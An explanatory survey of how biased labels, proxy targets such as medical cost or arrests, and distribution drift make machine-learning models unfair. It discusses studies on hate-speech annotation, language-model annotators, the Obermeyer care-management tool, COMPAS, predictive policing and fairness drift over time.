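The best-known case of human annotators making more labelling errors for one group concerns tweets. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, that paid online workers had labelled for toxic language. The more a tweet resembled African American English, a dialect that many African Americans use, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35). A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly flagged 46.3 per cent of inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of those in white-aligned English. These rates treat the annotators' labels as correct, so they do not count tweets that both the annotators and the classifier wrongly called offensive. *Racial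 Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found similar bias in classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data.

A correlation doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, since tweets in one dialect might really be more offensive on average. To test this, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets. Workers given no information about the author said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5 per cent of cases. This fell to 33.1 per cent when workers were told the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1 per cent when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same each time, so part of the original rating came from the workers' ignorance of the dialect. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop may instead reflect a wish not to look prejudiced. Three-quarters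 of the workers were white.

Some questions may have no true label. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, three annotators judged each comment and the majority decided the label. When the annotators were split, models disagreed with the majority 30 to 45 per cent of the time, while a randomly chosen annotator would disagree with it a third of the time. Much of what counts as model error on these comments is ordinary disagreement between people. If most annotators come from one group, the majority label mostly reflects that group's view.

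In medical records, a patient with an undiagnosed disease appears healthy, so a true positive becomes a negative, as Blum and Stangl assume. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that women and people on lower incomes often receive less accurate diagnoses of cancer and other illnesses. (Predicting the cost of care in place of medical need is a separate problem, and can mislead even when every figure is accurate.) But the theory also requires errors to be unrelated to the features, and missed diagnoses are unlikely to meet that condition. Doctors presumably miss a disease more often in patients with unusual symptoms or few appointments, so a model trained on the records will underestimate their risk.

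### Labels written by language models

Developers and researchers now often use large language models to label data. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 such models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The dialect experiment used 35 pairs of short texts with the same content, one in standard American English and the other in African American English. All 19 models called the African American English texts professional less often, by 77 percentage points on average. They judged the writers of those texts hireable 31 points less often on average. Eighteen models also called the African American English texts toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 points.

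The first result may reflect a convention rather than an error, because "professional" can mean conforming to the standard dialect. The toxicity result is harder to explain this way, because the content was identical in both dialects. However, the test used only thirty-five pairs, and the dialect versions came from applying a list of grammatical features to standard sentences, which is not how people write. Newer models may also behave differently.

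In a second experiment, Törnberg changed only the name in a text, and the effects were far smaller. Black names made models 1.2 points more likely to label a text as aggressive, and all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly *more* hireable than people with white names. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained their models against the kind of bias that auditors look for most often. An audit that swapped names would then miss a model's bias against the dialect. The usual check, comparing a small sample of the model's labels with human ones, may also miss it, because the sample may contain few texts in the dialect and the human labels may have the same bias.

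Other studies report different patterns of error. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, describes two older models that consistently labelled too few texts as abusive, which is a class-dependent error. It also cites work from 2025 in which models showed distinct political leanings when they labelled media bias. Choosing a bigger model is not a dependable fix. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on hate speech and found that some smaller models were more stable than larger ones.

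*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that, on three datasets, the rate at which a language model disagreed with human annotators hardly varied with the annotators' demographic group. None of 21 tests found a significant difference. This is compatible with Törnberg's finding, which concerns the people who write the texts rather than those who judge them, because a model can agree equally well with annotators of every background and still treat writers unequally.

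### Biased outlines in images

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) studies label bias in segmentation, where the labels are outlines that annotators draw around an object, such as a tumour. The model learns from these outlines to mark which pixels of an image belong to the object. If annotators draw tighter outlines for one group of patients, the model may do so too, and a surgeon or radiotherapist may rely on the result.

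The researchers created the bias themselves so that they would have the correct outlines for comparison. They took 30,000 photographs of faces with existing outlines, shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women, and left the men's unchanged. They then measured the gap between men and women in how well the model's outlines overlapped with the correct ones, and repeated the measurement using the biased ones.

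| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured on biased labels | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

Anyone with only the biased labels would conclude that fairness had improved slightly, when the true gap had tripled. Parikh and colleagues call this the biased ruler effect. It probably arose because the model learned to draw small outlines for women once most of the labels for women were too small, so its predictions matched them. The distance between the model's average latent representations of men and women also grew from 7.5 to 19.0 as the share of shrunken outlines rose from 0 to 100 per cent, since telling the sexes apart now helped it to predict the labels.

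Standard remedies did little to reduce the gap for faces. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, training with equalized odds or demographic parity constraints left the true gap at 5.7 or 5.6 points, and methods designed for random label noise left it at 5.8 or more. The study's method learns a separate drawing style for each group, then applies the style of the group with better labels to everyone. This reduced the gap to 0.5 points, or from 21.0 to 8.9 when all of the women's outlines were wrong. On images of skin lesions, the fairness constraints also helped, but the method did better. On images of cells, it did no better than the constraints. The method also needs somebody to identify the group with better labels. When a program instead chose the group that was easier to learn, the gap for faces fell only to 4.2 points. If every group's outlines are biased, the method will reproduce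 the bias.

Machine-made test labels can distort an audit even when the model is fair. *False Confidence* (2026) examines a set of neck scans in which experts outlined some of the bones and a program trained on their outlines labeled the rest. A new model trained on the same expert outlines produces results closer to the program's than to the experts'. Scoring the new model against the program's labels overstated its performance by about 8 points out of 100. It also made scores within each group look more uniform than they were, so a trivial difference between groups could appear statistically significant. The model was fair by sex, race and age when scored against the experts' labels. The evidence comes from one institution and one part of the body.

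### Correcting labels without knowing the truth

Suppose the files show that 48 per cent of group B repaid, against 60 per cent of group A. Group B's true rate might be 48 per cent, with no errors, or 60 per cent, with a fifth of its repayments wrongly recorded as defaults. The recorded rates are the same in both cases, so every correction method needs either an assumption about the true labels or evidence from outside the files.

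The version of reweighting that Blum and Stangl analyse assumes equal base rates. The lender gives group B's recorded repayers extra weight until their ratio to recorded defaulters matches group A's. Here the weight is (60/40)/(48/52) = 1.625. An applicant in group B then needs a true probability of about 0.48 to be approved, instead of 0.625, so the correction slightly overshoots. If the true base rates differ, reweighting introduces an error where there was none. It can also miss errors when records are missing. Suppose 100 of 400 people are true positives. If half of them are mislabelled and 200 of the 300 negatives never enter the files, 50 of the remaining 200 records are positive. This matches the true rate of 25 per cent, so reweighting changes nothing.

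A lender that knows its label error rates can correct for them during training. In the method that Wang and colleagues adapt, with *f* = 0.2 and no errors in the other direction, each recorded positive in group B counts 1.25 times as a positive and −0.25 times as a negative. Across many records, the negative weights cancel the effect of the mislabelled repayers. When many artificial errors were added to the Adult data, the method cut the largest gap in the model's error rates between men and women from 8.4 percentage points to about 1.5, whether the label error rates were known or estimated from the data. But on a set of only 1,000 German credit records, it increased the gap from 2.7 points to more than 11. On the Adult data without added errors, the gap rose from 0.5 to 3.5 points and accuracy fell from 84 to 77 per cent.

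*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) lets developers write down how they think the bias arose, for example that officers reject 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants from poor neighbourhoods, and then train the model to predict what the labels would have been without that bias. The developers must take these error rates from knowledge of the field or from a small set of records with both biased and unbiased labels. If the program learns the rates and the model together, many different combinations fit the data equally well, and some of them are biased.

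Relabelling methods change the labels that look wrong. Sulaiman and Roy link each record to the records most similar to it, strengthen the links within closely connected clusters, and combine this graph with the confidence of a model's predictions to decide which labels to correct. The graph is useful only if similar people tend to have the same true label and most of the labels around an error are right. If officers misrecorded nearly everyone from one neighbourhood, similar records would share the error and make it look correct. Sulaiman and Roy also add an incentive for demographic parity, which assumes that positive labels should be equally common in both groups. They report a better balance between accuracy and fairness than an earlier method achieved, but a method that rewards parity is expected to score well when fairness is measured by parity.

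Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection*, keep the labels unchanged and choose which records to train on, favouring those whose labels a large pretrained model rates as plausible. They too assume that fair labels would be independent of the sensitive attribute. Because the pretrained model may itself be biased, they add a penalty when its ratings differ between groups, but this would also suppress any real difference between them.

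Expert review needs weaker assumptions about the groups. Sulaiman and Roy describe a method by Tjandra and Wiens for medical data. A clinician checks the charts of a small set of patients, and the method learns from them where the recorded diagnoses tend to be wrong. It does not assume that the groups have equal base rates or that the errors take a particular form. But the reviewed charts must cover the kinds of error found in the rest of the data, and they must show whether each patient had the disease. A chart may not show this if nobody tested the patient.

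## What happens when the label measures something other than what matters?

Correcting label errors does not help when the label is accurate but measures the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital wants to find its sickest patients but uses a model to predict medical bills. Each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year for patients in group A but only $1,500 for patients in group B, who find it harder to get appointments. A patient in group B with four illnesses then costs $6,000, the same as a patient in group A with three. Even if every bill is correct and the model predicts them perfectly, it gives these two patients the same score, although the patient in group B is sicker.

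The model predicts a patient's bill as a stand-in for illness, and the unfairness comes from the difference between the groups in the cost of each illness. If each illness cost $1,500 in both groups, bills would rank patients correctly by illness.

### Construct validity

Social scientists call a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as medical need, intelligence or creditworthiness, a "construct". Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many unfair systems result from a mismatch between the construct and its measurement. They distinguish validity from reliability, which means getting the same result when measuring the same thing again. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

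One of their examples is the British benefits system Universal Credit, which added up the wages that reached a claimant's account in a one-month period. Someone paid a £1,000 salary on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so get less benefit, even though both payments were recorded correctly. The developers might have found the problem by moving the start of the period and checking whether a claimant's calculated income stayed the same.

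Jacobs and Wallach recommend several tests of validity. Does the measurement cover everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else? Does it agree with other measurements that experts trust? Does it vary with something it should be unrelated to? Does it predict other things that the construct should predict? What happens to people when an institution uses it? No single test is enough to establish validity, and agreement with another measurement is weak evidence if both have the same flaw. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this framework to language models that grade the output of other models.

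A measurement can also accurately capture the wrong construct, as Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*. For example, even an excellent measure of future spending doesn't justify assigning extra nurses to the patients with the highest spending.

### Predicting cost in place of medical need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers obtained the tool's scores and inputs, and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured,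 at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

The tool predicted cost almost equally well for Black and white patients. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

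This happens because care for Black patients costs $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients have lower costs for surgery and specialist care, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor even with insurance, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes also contribute. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

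To see how the gap affected the programme, the researchers simulated a tool without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. However, the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real tool would have to predict.

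Obermeyer and colleagues therefore trained three models in the same way, without race as an input, but each to predict a different target. The table describes the patients in the top 3 per cent of each model's scores. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
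| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled Black patients' share, though it remained far below the simulated 46.5 per cent. The models differed much less on the usual performance measures, so a developer who looked only at those would have had little reason to prefer one target to another.

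Doctors did not make up for the tool's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 per cent. By the paper's test, this difference could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. In an experiment, a new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. In 2019 the company and the researchers were still working on a better version for hospitals. In 2026, Adebamowo and colleagues still list the use of cost for need among the recurrent failures of health research.

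The problem appears to extend beyond one hospital and one group. Ou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts*, analysed national surveys of about 20,000 American adults from 2009 and another 20,000 from 2016. White people had the highest median spending in both years and Hispanic people the lowest. Only the part of these gaps due to differences in health reflects medical need. Differences in income, education, employment and insurance also contributed, and some of the gaps remained after adjustment for all these factors.

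### What arrest records measure

Courts that use tools such as COMPAS want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. But according to its documentation, COMPAS predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This leaves out crimes that don't lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people.

Critics usually worry that police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct. Good evidence supports this for offences that police go looking for, such as drug and traffic offences. Many evaluations of risk tools therefore count only arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tests whether this solves the problem, using about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016, each with one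 victim and one offender.

Police were more likely to arrest white offenders, making an arrest in 56 per cent of incidents with a white offender and 42 per cent of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62 against 44 per cent) and robbery (36 against 19 per cent), and small for rape (27 against 25 per cent).

Most of the gap came from where the crimes happened. Police made an arrest in 26 per cent of simple assaults in Memphis and 54 per cent in Nashville. Black people made up 89 per cent of the offenders in Memphis and 57 per cent in Nashville. Within each city, Black and white offenders faced similar arrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. The data can't show which explanation is right, and they omit unreported crimes.

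The direction of the bias therefore depends on the offence and the place. A model trained on assault arrests would underestimate reoffending more in Memphis than in Nashville, while a model trained on drug arrests would probably overestimate it wherever police search hardest. A tool that predicts arrests of any kind mixes these effects, and it's impossible to tell from arrest records alone which group it favours overall.

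### Patrols that create their own data

Police departments have also used crime records to decide where to patrol. Officers find more crime where they spend more time, so software that learns from their discoveries can send them back to the same places regardless of the true crime rate. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explain this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* using an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

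Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to area A and 11 per cent of visits to area B. A fair division would give area A about 48 per cent of patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that area B ends up with all of them. The reason is easiest to see if each month's patrols are divided in proportion to the previous month's discoveries. Equal patrols yield discoveries in the ratio 10 to 11. Patrols in that ratio yield discoveries in the ratio 100 to 121, because area B now has both more crime and more patrols. After twelve updates area A gets 24 per cent of patrols, and after twenty-four it gets 9 per cent.

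Even if the two crime rates are equal, the urn does not settle on an equal division. When it starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run division is equally likely, so chance in the early draws determines which area appears to have more crime.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they do not depend on patrols. If these reports match the true crime rates and carry a tenth of the weight in the data, the paper's formula gives area A 38 per cent of patrols. If they carry half the weight, area A gets 46 per cent, which is close to fair. But residents who distrust the police may report fewer crimes, so these data can be biased too. Ensign and colleagues show how to prevent the loop by adjusting the crime data before the software receives them.

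The urn is a simplification, but a more realistic simulation had a similar result. Ensign and colleagues describe how, in 2016, Lum and Isaac ran PredPol, a commercial program, on Oakland's crime records and compared its drug crime predictions with estimates of drug use from public health data. The program repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved further and further from the estimates.

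### COMPAS as a test dataset

The COMPAS data have become a standard test for new fairness methods. ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, looked up their later arrests until the end of March 2016, and published the results. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a mistake in the file that most researchers use. Anyone screened after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica removed those who had not been rearrested but kept 998 who had, which raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent.

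The mistake distorts base rates and the share of "high-risk" defendants with a new arrest, both of which matter in any test of predictive parity. It does not affect ProPublica's finding about false positives, because the false positive rate depends only on people without a new arrest.

Correcting the COMPAS file would not make it a good test. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) identifies problems with almost every part of it. The label records arrests rather than crimes. The features include past arrests, which reflect the habits of the local police. The race field treats "Hispanic" as a race and has no category for Pacific Islanders. Datasets of this kind also record only how people behave after release, so they can't show what those in detention would have done. A method that equalises error rates on such data equalises errors in predicting arrests, which may widen the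 gap between groups in errors at predicting crimes.

Bao and colleagues advise against using COMPAS as a general-purpose benchmark, especially without help from people who know the criminal justice system. They blame its popularity partly on reviewers, who may reject a paper that leaves out the usual datasets. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts their criticisms but uses the data anyway, to compare its method with an earlier one. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) also uses COMPAS as its real-world example. It audits the scores, which avoids the problem with the label, but its features still include previous offences. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) credits the dataset with drawing attention to the subject but notes its limits as a benchmark.

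### When a useful feature makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding features can make a model worse when it predicts a stand-in for the outcome that matters. Developers often give a model every feature they have because they assume that extra information can only help.

Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, half the people are frequent offenders, with an 80 per cent chance of committing a crime in any year, and the other half have a 20 per cent chance. Nobody commits more than one crime a year. Police make an arrest for 75 per cent of crimes in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and 25 per cent in the other. Now consider only people with no arrest last year.

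| People with no arrest last year | Heavily patrolled | Lightly patrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent offenders | 32% | 46% |
| Chance of a crime next year | 39% | 47% |
| Chance of an arrest next year | 29% | 12% |

A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour where police catch most offenders, so people with clean records in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood are less likely to commit a crime. But they are more likely to be arrested, so a model that predicts arrests and uses the neighbourhood will wrongly rate them as the greater risk. Without the neighbourhood, the model gives everyone in the table a score of 19 per cent. That is too low for both neighbourhoods, but the average squared distance from the true chance of a crime is 0.063, compared with 0.078 when the model uses the neighbourhood.

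Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a general condition. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the stand-in target, *X* the features already in the model and *Z* the feature under consideration. Leaving *Z* out improves predictions of *Y* if the model's prediction is linear in *Z* and, among people with the same *X*, *Z* is correlated with *Y′* and *Y* in opposite directions. The same holds if *Z* is correlated with *Y′* but not with *Y*. If the stand-in target differs from the true outcome only by independent random error, the usual advice to include more features is generally right.

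Developers can calculate the correlation with *Y′* from their data, but usually not the correlation with *Y*. The paper's study of arrests, for example, used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county to compare two models that predict future arrest. One used a person's age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the latest arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Because nobody knows who committed further crimes, the researchers simulated this under a range of assumptions. The simpler model predicted crime better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, while the fuller model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

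For the care programme, the researchers could check predictions against health. They used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, and trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, and the simpler one used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The simpler model found more patients with at least three chronic diseases and selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. A hospital that has only cost as a target can therefore reduce the harm by removing features, though the result does not show which of the 22 removed features caused the harm.

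### Choosing a better target

The choice of target should start from the decision the model will inform. A care programme should go to the patients who would benefit most from it, and neither cost nor illness measures that directly. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, which is an argument for predicting avoidable costs. A count of chronic conditions can miss illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. Measuring benefit would require comparing similar patients inside and outside the programme.

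Developers can train a model on each candidate target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and compare which patients each model selects. They can also check whether patients from different groups who have the same score are equally healthy, using measures that none of the models predicts, such as blood pressure, as the researchers did for the original tool. A target is suspect if one group is consistently sicker at the same score.

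Sometimes defining a label more precisely is enough to improve it. Pretrial tools often predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, and courts treat this as the risk that the defendant will flee. Bao and colleagues point out that many people miss hearings because of work, transport or childcare. A label that separated these people from those who flee would let a court send the first group text message reminders instead of detaining them.

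Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample when measuring it for everyone costs too much. A sample too small to train a model may still be large enough to show which features help. For crime, researchers can ask people about their own offending, which captures some of what arrest records miss, although people may not answer honestly.

When nobody can measure the true outcome even for a sample, developers can simulate it under several plausible assumptions, as in the study of felony arrests, and check whether the same model performs best under each. If it does not, their choice of model depends on an assumption, which they should state. They should also be wary of features with no direct bearing on the outcome, and should describe a model trained on arrests as a predictor of arrest, not of crime. In some cases it may be better not to build a model.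 Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, give the example of predictive policing, where they expect many of the ethical objections to remain even if accuracy improves.

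## What happens when the training data are out of date?

A lender can choose a sensible target, record it correctly and still train an unfair model, because conditions may have changed since it collected the data. Such changes seldom affect everyone equally, so the model's performance may decline sooner or further for one group than for another. Fairness drift is a change over time in the gaps between groups in a deployed model's performance.

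### What can change

The mix of people can change. If group B grows from a tenth of applicants to a third and its members are otherwise like earlier ones, the model is as accurate for each group as before, but its errors on group B affect more people. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year at a Tennessee medical centre, about one flagged patient in 19 was a true case. When the centre began using the model on a much broader population, the rate fell to one in 136, although it hardly changed among patients like the original ones.

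In label shift, base rates change, as when a factory closes and fewer people in one part of town can repay. In covariate shift, people's features change, but those with the same features are as likely to repay as before. If many people in group B take up delivery work, which was rare when the lender collected its data, the model has little basis for scoring them. In concept drift, the link between features and outcome changes, as in the earlier example of retail workers and missed payments. If group B contains more retail workers, it bears more of the outdated penalty. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) note in *Drift Happens* that these changes rarely occur alone.

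Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, measured a change in the link between risk factors and arrest using data on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested as a young adult, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s. One model overestimated the younger people's chance of arrest by 89 per cent and another by 56 per cent. The first model's overestimate ranged from about 67 to 122 per cent across three racial groups. Lowering every prediction by the same amount would not have been enough, because the models also ranked people wrongly. On average, only 53 per cent of the people an old model placed in the riskiest quarter were also placed there by a model trained on their own generation.

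Whether a gap between groups persists depends on what has changed. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) list conditions that guarantee a fairness measure stays the same.

| Measure | Stays the same if |
|---|---|
| Error rate among people with the same features | The link between features and outcome has not changed |
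| Demographic parity gap | Each group has the same mix of features as before |
| Equalized odds gap | Within each group, people with the same true label have the same mix of features as before |

If only the link between people's features and their outcomes changes, the model approves the same kinds of people as before. The demographic parity gap stays the same, even though many of the decisions may now be wrong.

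Real changes can violate all three conditions at once. Schrouff and colleagues tested a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points among American patients and 12.86 among Colombian patients. Compared with the American patients, the Colombian patients were older, those of the same age and sex had different skin conditions, and photographs of the same skin condition differed. These differences were between places, but the same things can change over a few years.

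### When only the base rates change

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out what happens in the simplest case. A disease becomes more common in one group, say, but sick people in that group have the same symptoms and test results as sick people had before, and healthy people also look the same as before. The model's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) therefore stay the same, but the share of people it flags still depends on the base rate, *π*, as it did for loan approvals:

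share of the group that the model flags = *π* × TPR + (1 − *π*) × FPR.

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, and both groups start with a base rate of 0.2. The base rate in group B then doubles to 0.4.

| | Group A, and group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share of the group that the model flags | 32% | 44% |
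| Share of flagged people who are sick | 50% | 73% |

The equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps are still zero, but there is now a demographic parity gap of 12 percentage points, and flagged patients in the two groups are no longer equally likely to have the disease. If a score of 0.5 used to mean a 50 per cent chance of disease, it now means a 73 per cent chance in group B. A doctor who relied on the score would underestimate those patients' risk, even though the model's error rates haven't changed.

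Asiaee and Aryan prove that demographic parity can't hold both before and after such a change unless the model does no better than chance or the changes in the two groups' base rates happen to offset each other exactly. If TPR − FPR is the same in both groups, both base rates must move by the same number of percentage points for the changes to offset.

They also propose a way to restore demographic parity without new labels. If the model now flags 44 per cent of group B, and its true and false positive rates are still 0.8 and 0.2, the formula gives a new base rate of (0.44 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4. The method uses this estimate to correct the scores, then sets a separate threshold for each group so that the model flags the same share of each. On simulated data, it reduced the demographic parity gap from 10.6 to 2.0 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 82.7 to 81.0 per cent. The equalized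 odds gap, here the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates between groups, rose from 2.9 to 15.2 points, because demographic parity and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ.

The result depends on the assumption that the mix of features among people with the same true label hasn't changed. This is most plausible when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Even then, it fails if the new cases are milder than the old ones, or if a hospital adopts a more sensitive test. It is less plausible for loans, because in a recession people with steady jobs and clean records start to default, and the mix of features among defaulters changes. The experiments on simulated data and on the Adult census records can't show how often the assumption holds, because Asiaee and Aryan created the shifts themselves in a way that satisfied it.

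### Ten years of surgical predictions

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for fairness drift in 1,739,666 surgical cases from hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on 2013 cases to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then tested the models on each quarter's cases from 2014 to 2023.

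They also ran a second version of each model alongside the original. A program monitored how well the second version's predicted risks matched actual outcomes for all patients together, and recalibrated the scores when the match worsened. It did this twice for the death model, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia.

The table gives the gaps between women and men in 2013, in percentage points, and what happened to the first two afterwards. Specificity is the share of patients without the complication whom the model does not flag. Sensitivity is another name for the true positive rate.

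| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, women minus men | +12.5 | +9.6 | +9.0 |
| Specificity, women minus men | +12.5 | +11.4 | +9.3 |
| Sensitivity, women minus men | No clear gap | −13.8 | −17.9 |
| Accuracy and specificity gaps without updates | Widened | Widened | Widened |
| Effect of updates on those gaps | Widened less | Returned to near their starting size | No clear effect |

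Women had fewer complications than men, and each model used one threshold for everyone. This probably explains why the models raised fewer false alarms about women but missed more of their readmissions and pneumonias. Over time, men fell further behind women in both accuracy and specificity. If only the base rates had changed, specificity would have stayed the same for each sex, so the drift must have had other causes as well.

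The pneumonia model's accuracy also changed differently by race. In 2013 the model was about one point more accurate for Black patients than for white patients, but its accuracy then fell faster for Black patients and a gap opened. Updates improved accuracy for both groups without closing the gap. The readmission model got worse overall too, but its racial gaps stayed stable.

Two of the original models, those for death and pneumonia, became fairer by another measure, the gap between men and women in how well predicted risk matched actual risk. In the pneumonia model, the gap shrank because the match got worse for men and stayed the same for women. Updating that model restored much of the match for men, which left a larger gap than not updating it. A hospital that compared the two versions only by this gap would have chosen the one that served men worse.

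Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many measures without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. Only 9 per cent of the cases involved women, so the starting estimates for women are uncertain. Groups other than Black and white patients were too small to analyse. The study shows that gaps can move in either direction after training, but not which way they will move in another hospital.

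### Fixed values in a moving market

Gaps can also change while a model's output stays the same. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied Cook County, Illinois, where an assessor estimates the value of each home every three years and owners pay property tax in proportion to that estimate. The assessor had long valued cheaper homes at a higher share of their market price than expensive ones, so their owners paid more tax relative to what their homes were worth.

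To measure this, Liu took the ratio of each home's assessed value to its sale price, then found the slope of the ratio's logarithm against the logarithm of the price. A slope of zero would mean that cheap and expensive homes had the same ratio on average. In the southern suburbs in 2017 the slope was −0.46, so a home that sold for twice as much as another had a ratio about 27 per cent lower on average. The slope then moved to −0.38, or about 23 per cent, before anyone had reassessed any homes. Prices were rising fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods, so the old valuations there became less excessive.

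In 2023 the county introduced a new machine-learning model in these suburbs, and the slope didn't measurably improve. The model had learned from sales during the boom, but prices had since stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, so its values there were too high. In Chicago, where the old valuations were just as unfair but prices in fast-rising neighbourhoods kept rising, the slope had fallen by about half under the same system in 2021. The Chicago reform also included new data and a special adjustment, so the model may not account for all of the improvement. Evaluating the model in only one of these places would have been misleading.

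### A benchmark from 1994

Old data can mislead researchers as well as lenders and hospitals. The Adult dataset, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, comes from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. More than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used it by 2021, according to *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021). It remains popular. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), which covers methods for training a shared model without pooling the data, found it in 33 of 48 works. Asiaee and Aryan used it in 2026.

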